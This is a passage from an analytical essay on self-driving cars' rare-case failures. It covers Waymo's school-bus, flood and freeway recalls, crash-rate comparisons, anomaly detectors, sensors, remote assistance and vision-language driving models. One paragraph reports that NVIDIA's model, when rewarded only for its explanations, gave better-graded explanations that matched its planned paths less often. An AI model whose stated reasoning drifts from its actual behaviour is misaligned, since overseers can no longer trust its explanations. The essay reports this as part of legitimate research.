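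Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped to load or unload children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars passed stopped school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet by mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature that stops the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

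By this account, the car recognised the bus and stopped for it, so the fault was in its decision-making. It was also a regression, because the feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed a different part of the system. The fifth step of the collection loop is supposed to catch such side effects.

The first event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a Waymo stopped at a side street next to a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along its other side past the extended stop arm. MPR News (2025) reported that a local television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.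 It considered earlier, similar incidents very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company sent a fix to every car between 5 and 17 November. By then, Austin's school district had compiled its own list of violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited the district's count of 19 and asked whether Waymo had a fix, would file a recall, and would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

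By the end of the year, Waymo and the district had also spent half a day collecting data with at least seven school buses, according to WIRED. Of the steps taken in this case, this one most resembles adding edge-case data, but Waymo has not said publicly whether it had trained its software on the recordings by January, when more violations occurred.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one of them. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and dry weather, an empty Waymo stopped for an oncoming school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the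 bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

This time the car correctly stopped, but a person gave the wrong answer to its question. The question suggests that the car's software was uncertain whether the signals were on, although Waymo may have programmed its cars to ask as a routine precaution. More training images of buses could have prevented the error only if they had made the software certain enough not to ask. Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in March that companies' standards and qualifications for remote workers vary widely, and urged the agency to investigate.

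Two days after that incident, a Waymo passed another Austin bus on a route for children with special needs. On 19 January, a car drove past a bus with its stop arm out while children waited to cross. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises a February report by The Verge, reported at least 24 such incidents in the school year, including at least four since the update. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at the start and end of the school day, according to Education Week (2026).

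In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's new school year had begun on 18 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*, so Waymo's claim covers nearly twelve weeks of it. But a car can pass a bus without being cited, and no citation followed the event of 22 September, which Waymo found through its own monitoring.

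### How much the November fix achieved

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the periods before and after it differ greatly in length. If the earlier incidents all fell within the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and the later ones within the roughly 35 school weeks up to November 2026, the later incidents would be a majority even if the weekly rate had dropped by nearly three-quarters. The fleet also grew in that time, so the rate per mile could have fallen further. The total number of incidents would help show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA has withheld it, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

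Austin's figures suggest a partial improvement. The district counted 19 violations in about 14 weeks up to late November, and at least five more by early February, a period with about seven weeks of school. The recorded rate fell from about 1.4 a week to 0.7, although the numbers are small and may be incomplete. Bus-mounted cameras record these violations, so the count misses any that involve a bus without a working camera.

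Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that begins three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo also refers in its recall report to "increased rates" of such events in October, which implies that some had happened before. The November fix may therefore have removed the cause that Waymo found and left others in place.

The Austin district has compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers, 98% of whom, it says, do not commit a second violation after the first. This compares one person's few encounters with those of a whole fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person meets ten more stopped school buses during the year and wrongly passes one in every 500. The chance of a clean record is

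(1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

A fleet that makes the same error once in 500 encounters would commit 20 violations if it met 10,000 stopped buses. A useful comparison would need the number of buses that Waymo's cars met and stopped for correctly, and the equivalent figure for human drivers. The district still has a point about learning. Other drivers learn nothing from one person's fine, whereas a software fix reaches the whole fleet within days, so a second violation of the same kind is more surprising from a fleet than from another human driver.

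The case is a poor test of whether adding edge-case data works, because Waymo attributed the original fault to a decision and its remedy changed the car's priorities. A person caused the best-documented failure after the remedy, and nobody outside the company knows what happened to the recordings. The case does show that repairing a known problem can take months even under favourable conditions. School buses have a standard colour and standard signals, the cars usually recognised them, and Waymo knew exactly what the cars should have done. Yet by Waymo's own account, the citations continued into 2026, months after the fix reached every car.

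### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The affected software dates back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for four years before a car met the conditions that exposed it.

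Waymo can simulate flooded streets, and the simulated images could teach a network to detect water. But according to Waymo, the car in San Antonio had already detected the water and chose the wrong response.

As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the cars' *operating limits* (the places, weather and speeds in which they are allowed to run) on the day of the incident. It changed the maps and kept the cars away from fast roads at times of higher flood risk. This requires no improvement in what the car recognises or decides, but someone has to know in advance where and when a flood is likely. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it listed the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

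A sudden storm in Atlanta later in May showed the weakness of this approach. Streets flooded before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory, and several Waymos got stuck. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip by the newspaper's videographer Rachael Knudsen, whose car got stuck three times. It first pulled into a flooded church car park, apparently for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through easily in the lane to its left. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

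Knudsen thought that the car couldn't sense the water ahead. Driving into it at normal speed looks more like a failure of recognition than the slow approach in San Antonio, but a passenger can't tell what the software detected. It may have detected the water but classified it as shallow. A puddle and a deep flood can look much the same from the front, so some of these scenes may be what Jiang and colleagues at Waymo call *hard*, meaning that the sensors don't supply enough information. If so, more images of flooded roads would help less than other evidence, such as seeing cars drive through the next lane.

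### Closed freeway lanes

Failures in freeway construction zones come closer to testing whether fixes work, because they continued through two rounds of fixes and involved both recognition and decision. Between 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix failed six times to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones, according to the technology site Neowin. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

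Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and filed a recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the cars entered closed lanes in construction zones. They failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Training on images of cones and closure signs might help with the recognition failure, but a car that enters a closed lane to avoid fast traffic needs a better way to weigh one danger against another.

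Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports, and in August the company expanded its freeway service in California. Its cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, and a few days later three of its cars drove into lanes that construction crews had closed with cones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the purpose of that update, which was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures, not necessarily to help them recognise closures better.

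California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the company's corrective actions. Waymo pointed out that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended its freeway service in other states too.

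Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, seven cars failed together in the Bay Area in May, and three did so in November. Cars that run the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same unfamiliar arrangement of cones, so these 15 entries may represent only a few kinds of case. Clusters like this also make it hard to judge a repair from a few weeks of incidents, because one badly marked closure can produce as many violations as a month of ordinary driving. Still, the spring repair clearly did not eliminate the problem. Waymo spent two months on the repair before returning to freeways, and the same broad kind of failure came back within three months.

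A broad label may cover many different cases, as the repair experiments showed with groups such as "public service vehicles". Construction zones vary in their signs, cones, lighting and layout, and crews change them overnight. Waymo could have fixed every closure on its list in July and still encountered new ones in October. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to run the July software on the exact scenes from April and May and compare the result with its performance on new closures. Waymo has presumably run tests like this, but the recall notices don't include the results.

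Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. The other was for cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A year earlier, the cars had similarly failed to stay stopped for school buses.

Several of these failures arose when two sensible aims conflicted. A car should stay stopped for a school bus, but it should also avoid holding up a bus. It should keep out of closed lanes, but it should also avoid other hazards on the freeway. A developer who tests each aim separately could find that both work and miss the failures that occur when they conflict. These conflicts are rare combinations like those described earlier, but of rules rather than things the car sees.

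### Emergency scenes and the meaning of "edge case"

On 15 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about their interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency crews, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The letter rejected the usual explanation, stating that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It called the failures a "functional insufficiency", meaning roughly that the system is inadequate for its job even when nothing in it has broken. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem.

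The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point to Waymo, which has the largest American fleet. In a well-known incident, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Video described in BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* shows the car straddling the road, creeping forward and stopping again before it pulls into a parking garage. The car may have failed to recognise the ambulance, or it may have recognised it but been unable to find a way out. The video doesn't show which, and the two problems need different fixes.

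Developers and regulators can disagree about whether such scenes are rare and both be right, because one may be counting per mile and the other per week. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an active emergency scene once every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every four years. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet 40 every week. Emergency scenes could also be edge cases in Koopman's sense, however often they happen, if the training data under-represent them. But that wouldn't excuse a developer for long, because fires, crashes and police roadblocks are foreseeable, and engineers can stage them without waiting for a fleet to encounter one.

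### More miles, more incidents

New failures also attracted attention in August. According to a New York Times report summarised in Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, Waymos blocked intersections as more than 100,000 people tried to leave San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and some people behind the cars were stuck for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Waymo's fleet had grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. The Star's headline, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), connected the failures to this growth.

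The number of incidents is the failure rate multiplied by the distance:

incidents = failures per mile × miles.

Incidents can increase even while the software steadily improves, if the cars drive many more miles. If failures per mile halve while miles grow fivefold, incidents rise to 2.5 times the earlier number. The company would have to cut its failure rate by 80% to keep the number constant. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymos tripled in a year while the crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Miles driven there must therefore have more than tripled.

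The same reasoning applies to new kinds of failure. Under the power law described earlier, the chance that an observation is of a new kind falls in proportion to n^−(1−1/a), where *n* is the number of observations so far. If a fleet's weekly miles and total miles both grow fivefold, each mile is less likely to reveal a new kind of failure, but the fleet drives five times as many miles each week.

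| Tail exponent *a* | New kinds per mile, as a share of the earlier rate | New kinds per week, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 1.7 times as many |
| 2 | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.9 times |
| 1.25 | 72% | 3.6 times |

The earlier example of 1,000 equally common kinds gives the opposite result. As total observations grew from 1,000 to 5,000, the fleet would meet about 90% fewer new kinds a week, even if it made five times as many observations a week.

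The reports of new surprises fit a heavy tail better, as Koopman would expect, but they don't prove that the tail is heavy. As Waymo grew, its cars also began driving on freeways and in new cities with different weather, which would bring new kinds of case even if the old roads had almost none left. Reporters may also be paying more attention. To separate these explanations, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars meet new kinds of failure in places where they have driven for years, such as Phoenix.

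### Crash rates

Waymo's main answer to its critics is that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Its estimates, given in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, run to the end of 2025 and compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities. They show 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, 83% fewer that trigger airbags and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. Entrepreneur gives a later company figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes. Each reduction comes from a ratio of rates:

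reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes / human miles).

An 82% reduction would mean that Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. The uncertainty is mainly in the human crash rate. People don't report every minor crash, so official records undercount human crashes and would understate Waymo's advantage. Differences in where and when Waymo's cars and people drive can distort the comparison in either direction. If Waymo keeps its cars off fast roads during storms while human drivers still use them, part of its advantage comes from avoiding dangerous conditions.

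The newsletter Understanding AI checked the claim another way, by reviewing 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving Waymo. The newsletter concluded that other drivers' mistakes had caused the great majority of the crashes and that the pattern was consistent with Waymo's figures.

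The review is a useful check, but it is not fully independent because it relied on crash descriptions that Waymo wrote. It also did not apply the same method to a group of human drivers, who get hit from behind at traffic lights too.

Waymo's own mistakes in these crashes were nearly always ones of excessive caution. One rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Traffic went around it for over two minutes, until an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Stopping whenever in doubt would therefore be a bad remedy for flooded roads, because a car that stops on a fast road to avoid water may cause a crash behind it.

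The crash figures are compatible with the recalls. The school-bus cases behind the 2025 recall involved no collisions, and the car that went into the creek in San Antonio was empty. Such failures hardly affect a crash rate, although each of them could have killed someone. Most of the miles behind the average are ordinary driving, where software has a large advantage because it can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. A fault that caused one serious crash in every 100 million miles would barely have changed the average, since it would have added about one crash to the 78 that Understanding AI reviewed.

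The crash figures are the best evidence in Waymo's favour if "closing the tail" only means making surprises rare enough for the intended use. If the figures are right, a fleet can meet new kinds of failure every week and still injure fewer people than the drivers it replaces. They are not evidence that the failures are running out, and regulators have not accepted a good average as an answer to repeated failures around schoolchildren, construction workers and ambulances.

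Tesla's record is harder to judge. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the company's safety statistics as seriously flawed. The letter also cites former Tesla employees who labelled video from cars with the Full Self-Driving software. They described repeatedly seeing clips in which a car hit a wall, drove into roadworks, didn't make way for emergency vehicles or came close to hitting children. The quoted recollections give no dates or rates, and they don't separate failures to recognise something from wrong decisions. They do suggest that Tesla was collecting such failures and sending them to labellers. Judging whether training on the clips reduced the failures would require failure rates for the same situations before and after.

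## Handling cases that were never in the training data

Developers wouldn't need to close the long tail with data if a car could reliably slow down, keep its distance or get help whenever it saw something unfamiliar. Kannan (2026), a vice president at the self-driving company Motional, argues for part of this position in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*. He calls it impossible to devise protocols for every edge case and argues that a driving model must be able to think through situations it has never encountered.

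Developers have four main ways to handle unfamiliar cases. They can detect that an image is unlike the training data, add sensors that register obstacles without identifying them, use models that reason from general knowledge, or restrict where the car drives and have people ready to help.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Schmidt and colleagues score how far a whole image lies from the training data.

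1. They run the image through the network's encoder, the part that turns pixels into a representation. This gives a list of numbers for each region of the image.
2. They average these lists to get a single list, *z*.
3. They do the same for every training image and store the results.
4. They find the stored list that is 50th closest to *z*, called *z*₍₅₀₎, and compute

s = −‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖².

A score near zero means at least 50 training images are similar to the image being tested. The system flags the image as unfamiliar if its score falls below a chosen threshold. A second version fits a set of bell curves to the stored lists and flags images that fall where the curves are low.

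The researchers trained their network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather. The table shows how many ordinary images each version wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | 50th-neighbour score | Bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather and night (ACDC) | 0.20% | 0.33% |
| Roads in India | 0.85% | 0.79% |
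| Cityscapes with added rain | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 62% | 64% |

The low rates may overstate how well the method works. The first two sets come from other cameras and places, so the score may partly reflect those differences. The fog images are altered copies of Cityscapes photographs, and the method does badly on them, although false alarms fall from 84% in the thinnest fog to 7% in the thickest. The method therefore mostly misses thin fog, which harms the network's accuracy least.

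An average over the whole image suits fog, but a distant person in a dinosaur costume fills only a few regions and barely changes it. For unfamiliar objects, Schmidt and colleagues use a measure of uncertainty at each pixel,

u = K / (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_K),

where *K* is the number of classes and each κ is the network's evidence for one class. With no evidence for any class, every κ is 1 and *u* is 1. With 19 classes and a total of 190, *u* is 0.1. A cluster of uncertain pixels suggests an unknown object, and in the researchers' examples the method picks out a bear and a frisbee. It can still fail on the dinosaur costume. If the network is confident that the green shape is a bush, *u* is low and no alarm follows.

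### Benchmarks for unexpected objects

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares about a dozen methods for finding unexpected objects in road scenes. The false-alarm rate here is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. On the general test of the Segment Me If You Can benchmark, the rate was 40.8% for a 2022 method and 2.0% for the best method in the comparison, which dates from 2024. On the benchmark's road-obstacle test, the best rate was 0.05%.

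A method's false-alarm rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. PixOOD, a 2026 method, has a rate of 54% on the general test and 4.3% on a similar collection, RoadAnomaly. LARAD has a rate of 0.04% on a set with artificially inserted objects but 11.6% on one with many very small obstacles. A developer could choose a method with a very low published rate and get many more false alarms on her own roads than that rate suggests.

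These methods also depend on training data. Developers often train them on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Mu and colleagues say this teaches a model to detect odd textures. A traffic cone has a familiar texture and is harmless on the roadside, but it may be a hazard in the lane. Mu and colleagues therefore made over 6,000 training images by moving ordinary street objects onto the road. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) presents VL-Anomaly, which instead uses features from a vision-language model to reduce false alarms on normal background.

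The benchmarks provide little information about rare conditions. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the anomalies in one widely used test set, RoadAnomaly21, are objects outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes. "Person" is one of those classes, so a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume wouldn't count as an anomaly.

### What a small false-alarm rate costs

Take the lowest rate in the table above, 0.2% of images, and a camera that supplies ten images a second. An hour of driving then produces

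36,000 × 0.002 = 72 false alarms.

Suppose one image in a million shows something unfamiliar. In a million images, the detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms and have a 95% chance of catching the unfamiliar one. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 20 mph is on the road for 100,000 hours, so it would have 7.2 million false alarms a week.

The system could wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, this would reduce false alarms to 0.002³, or eight per billion images, which is about one in 3,500 hours. The true improvement would be smaller because successive images are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. The actual figure would have to be measured on video.

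Whether 72 false alarms an hour are tolerable depends on how the car responds. Braking hard that often would cause crashes, but saving an image each time for later review takes few resources, so even a crude detector can help find new cases for the collection loop.

### Obstacles without names

Lidar measures distance directly. It sends out a pulse of laser light and times the reflection, so that

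distance = (speed of light × time) / 2.

A lidar pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to reach an object 30 metres away and return. If many reflections come from points above the road surface, something is standing there, and the car can avoid it without knowing what it is. A person in a dinosaur costume reflects laser pulses whether or not the training data included one. Software that names objects from lidar also has a long tail, as Jiang and colleagues showed in experiments on rare vehicles, but a simple test for whether something is in the way depends much less on familiar shapes.

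Waymo says that driving safely at scale without a human driver requires cameras, lidar and radar. It says lidar supplies the geometry, cameras detect signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Its cars also carry detailed maps, which let the onboard computer focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

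Tesla relies on cameras. At the company's 2019 event, Karpathy responded to the case for lidar by saying that people drive by sight on roads designed for sight. He called lidar a shortcut that avoids visual recognition, a problem a car has to solve anyway. Cameras can also provide some geometry. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in images from two cameras a known distance apart, and Mu and colleagues cite methods that use this shift to find unexpected obstacles.

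Neither Waymo's record nor Tesla's settles whether self-driving cars need sensors besides cameras. Waymo says its 200 million miles of driving have settled it, but those cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, so their record can't show how they would do without lidar. Tesla has so far failed to release a general unsupervised version of its self-driving software, but the two companies differ in much besides sensors. The best argument for extra sensors is that they fail for different reasons than cameras do. If cameras and lidar each missed one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in a million. Heavy rain can impair both at once, so the real figure would be worse, though probably still much better than one in 1,000.

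Karpathy is right that geometry leaves much of the problem unsolved. Lidar can locate a school bus but can't detect whether its red lights are flashing. It can detect a police officer's arm without determining what the gesture means. An extra sensor also wouldn't have helped the Waymo that stopped for a bus and then drove on.

### Reasoning about an unlisted sight

A vision-language model may have learned from text that floodwater hides the depth of a road, and that people in costume behave like other people. A car could use this knowledge in scenes missing from its own recordings. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic after a collision, where the officer's signals make sense only in context. Three months after publishing that example, the company recalled its driverless cars for failing to stay stopped when an officer signalled, so such models do not guarantee the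 right behaviour.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of this kind, called a vision-language-action model because it also plans the car's path. It produces its output in a fixed order:

[camera images, recent motion, reasoning, future path].

Each part depends on the parts before it. In a construction zone, for example, the model writes that it is moving right to avoid barriers, then plans a path that should match. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video clips labelled with the causes of each driving decision.

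On difficult recorded scenes, adding the written reasoning reduced the error of the planned path over six seconds from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, about 12%. The error was measured on the best of six proposed paths, which is an easier test than getting a single path right. NVIDIA also tested the model in 75 simulated scenes. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.87 kilometres compared with 0.86 without reasoning.

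Written reasoning can also sound better without improving the driving. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the planned paths became less accurate and matched the explanations less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the two corrected this.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' reasoning on 20,000 20-second clips of rare or difficult driving scenes from Motional's recordings. General models did poorly without further training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, correctly answered 54.9% of multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and 38.3% of those about the risks of alternative actions. Training on the dataset raised the scores of a much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 53.6% to 70.0% on the decision questions and from 44.7% to 81.6% on the risk questions.

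The researchers also scored planned paths from 0 to 100. The score multiplies measures of avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similarity to the human driver's path.

| Model | Planning score |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, with no training on this dataset | 50.5 |
| The researchers' model, trained on paths only | 65.0 |
| The same, also trained on reasoning about decisions | 70.9 |
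| The same, also trained on reasoning about positions, decisions and alternatives | 73.1 |

None of Huang and colleagues' versions in the table wrote out its reasoning while planning. A separate version that did so scored 70.2, slightly below the comparable 70.9, and took 1.7 seconds per scene instead of 0.2. A car at 40 mph travels about 30 metres in 1.7 seconds. The delay is avoidable, since NVIDIA reports 0.1 seconds for Alpamayo-R1 in a car, but the lack of improvement matters more here. The reasoning labels seem to have helped by teaching the model more about each training scene, rather than by enabling it to work out on the spot what to do about something new.

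The tests are also a weak measure of safety in unfamiliar scenes. The training and test clips come from the same collection, and the test replays recorded traffic instead of using a closed-loop simulation. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* that path error can be misleading. They removed the camera image from a small, three-billion-parameter driving model, leaving it only its instructions and the car's recent motion. On ordinary recordings, its path error rose by 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In simulated emergencies, its safety score fell by 14.6%, though even with the image it had collided in 77% of scenarios. This was one model, so others may use their cameras better.

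*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene affected the car's behaviour and what would happen if they changed. For example, a green light makes the car proceed, while a parked van to one side may have no effect. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, although most questions offered only two choices, and four models did worse than guessing. Models that gave better answers did not plan better paths. Training a general model to drive also lowered its score by 2 to 34 points, so a developer who chooses such a model for its general knowledge may lose some of that knowledge in training.

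### Pictures that contradict expectations

A model's general knowledge may be wrong about an unfamiliar sight, so the model has to rely on the image. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other is edited to change the number of parts, giving a car six wheels or a rabbit four ears, for example. The models had to count the parts.

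People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. The average for 16 vision-language models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the normal number, which suggests that they recognised the object and answered from memory. They made this mistake more often when a part was missing than when one had been added. Warning the models that the pictures might be altered raised the average by only 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason at length before answering added 3.8 points.

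The result is worrying for a detector that must notice what is odd about a scene, but a model that miscounts a car's wheels may still see the car. The main test also did not include the most capable models of late 2026, and the models it did include answered without extended reasoning. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reported an earlier test in which five leading models correctly counted the legs of animals with an extra leg only about 2% of the time. The two tests use different pictures, so the difference between their scores is only a rough sign of progress.

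*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested models on clear road scenes altered to show fog, rain or snow, and found that they often gave the same driving decision as for the original scenes. Five of the six models also did little better than chance when a question was negated, for instance by asking whether a car should not stop instead of whether it should. A model that can describe the dangers of fog may therefore fail to account for them when shown a foggy image.

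### From driving data to pretraining data

Reasoning models reduce the need to film every case, but they still depend on data. Alpamayo-R1 was trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, in addition to the pretraining of its vision-language model. The accuracy of such models also depends on how often a concept appeared in pretraining, as the studies of web-scale models found. Kannan, who argues for reasoning, writes that the right dataset becomes "the key factor".

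Edge-case data still mattered in the *nuReasoning* experiments. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, their best model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also made the training set smaller, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from having fewer roadworks. NVIDIA's results suggest that the amount of ordinary driving matters less after a point. Increasing the training set from 500,000 to 2 million clips, with the same amount of computing, reduced path error by less than 1%.

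Relying on pretraining instead can still be an improvement, because text describes many dangers that few cars have filmed, and one general model can supply knowledge about floods, parades and escaped animals. However, a developer who can search her own recordings for dinosaur costumes usually can't inspect all the data used to train a model she bought, so she has to find its gaps by testing it.

### Narrowing the service

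Schmidt and colleagues note that existing self-driving systems need particular weather, road types and mapped areas to work reliably. These operating limits remove part of the tail at once, without any retraining. Suppose that a condition accounts for a share *t* of driving time and a share *s* of dangerous surprises. If the company stops driving in it, the rate of surprises in the remaining service is multiplied by

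(1 − s) / (1 − t).

If rain makes up 10% of the time and 40% of the surprises, excluding it multiplies the hourly rate of surprises by 0.6/0.9, or about two-thirds. The company gives up a tenth of its service, probably when many people want a ride. Excluding a condition helps only if surprises are more frequent in it than elsewhere. Closing on Halloween would avoid many costumes, but mascots and people carrying mattresses appear all year, in places the company can't predict.

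Driving more slowly makes each unfamiliar sight less dangerous, though the car still meets just as many per mile. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 50 metres to stop from 50 mph needs about 12.5 from 25 mph. The car also captures more images of an unfamiliar object before reaching it. However, journeys take longer, and fast roads may be off limits because a slow car is a hazard there.

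Limits work only if the car can detect when it is about to cross one. Waymo's restriction on flooded roads relied partly on weather alerts, but in Atlanta the flooding came before any alert. A detector like that of Schmidt and colleagues could in principle recognise thick fog as it arrives, but the car would still need a safe place to stop. Limits also reduce what a company learns, because a fleet that never drives in snow records no failures in snow. The company will then have little data of its own when it wants to lift the restriction.

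### Asking a person

A remote worker can interpret scenes that the software can't, such as a man in a dinosaur costume, whom people recognise without special training. But remote help is slow. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 40 mph will travel almost 180 metres in that time, so it must usually slow down or stop before requesting help. Remote help therefore suits a blocked street or a parked bus, but it is nearly useless when a person steps into the road.

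The number of requests also has to stay low. If each of 4,000 cars sent one request an hour and each answer took a minute, the company would need about 67 people answering at any time. At the earlier calculation's rate of 72 false alarms an hour per car, it would need more than one person per car, so employing drivers would take fewer people. Raising the threshold for sending a request would reduce the number, but more unfamiliar cases would then go through without help.

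People also make mistakes. One worker wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Workers who answer hundreds of unnecessary questions may become less careful with the important ones.
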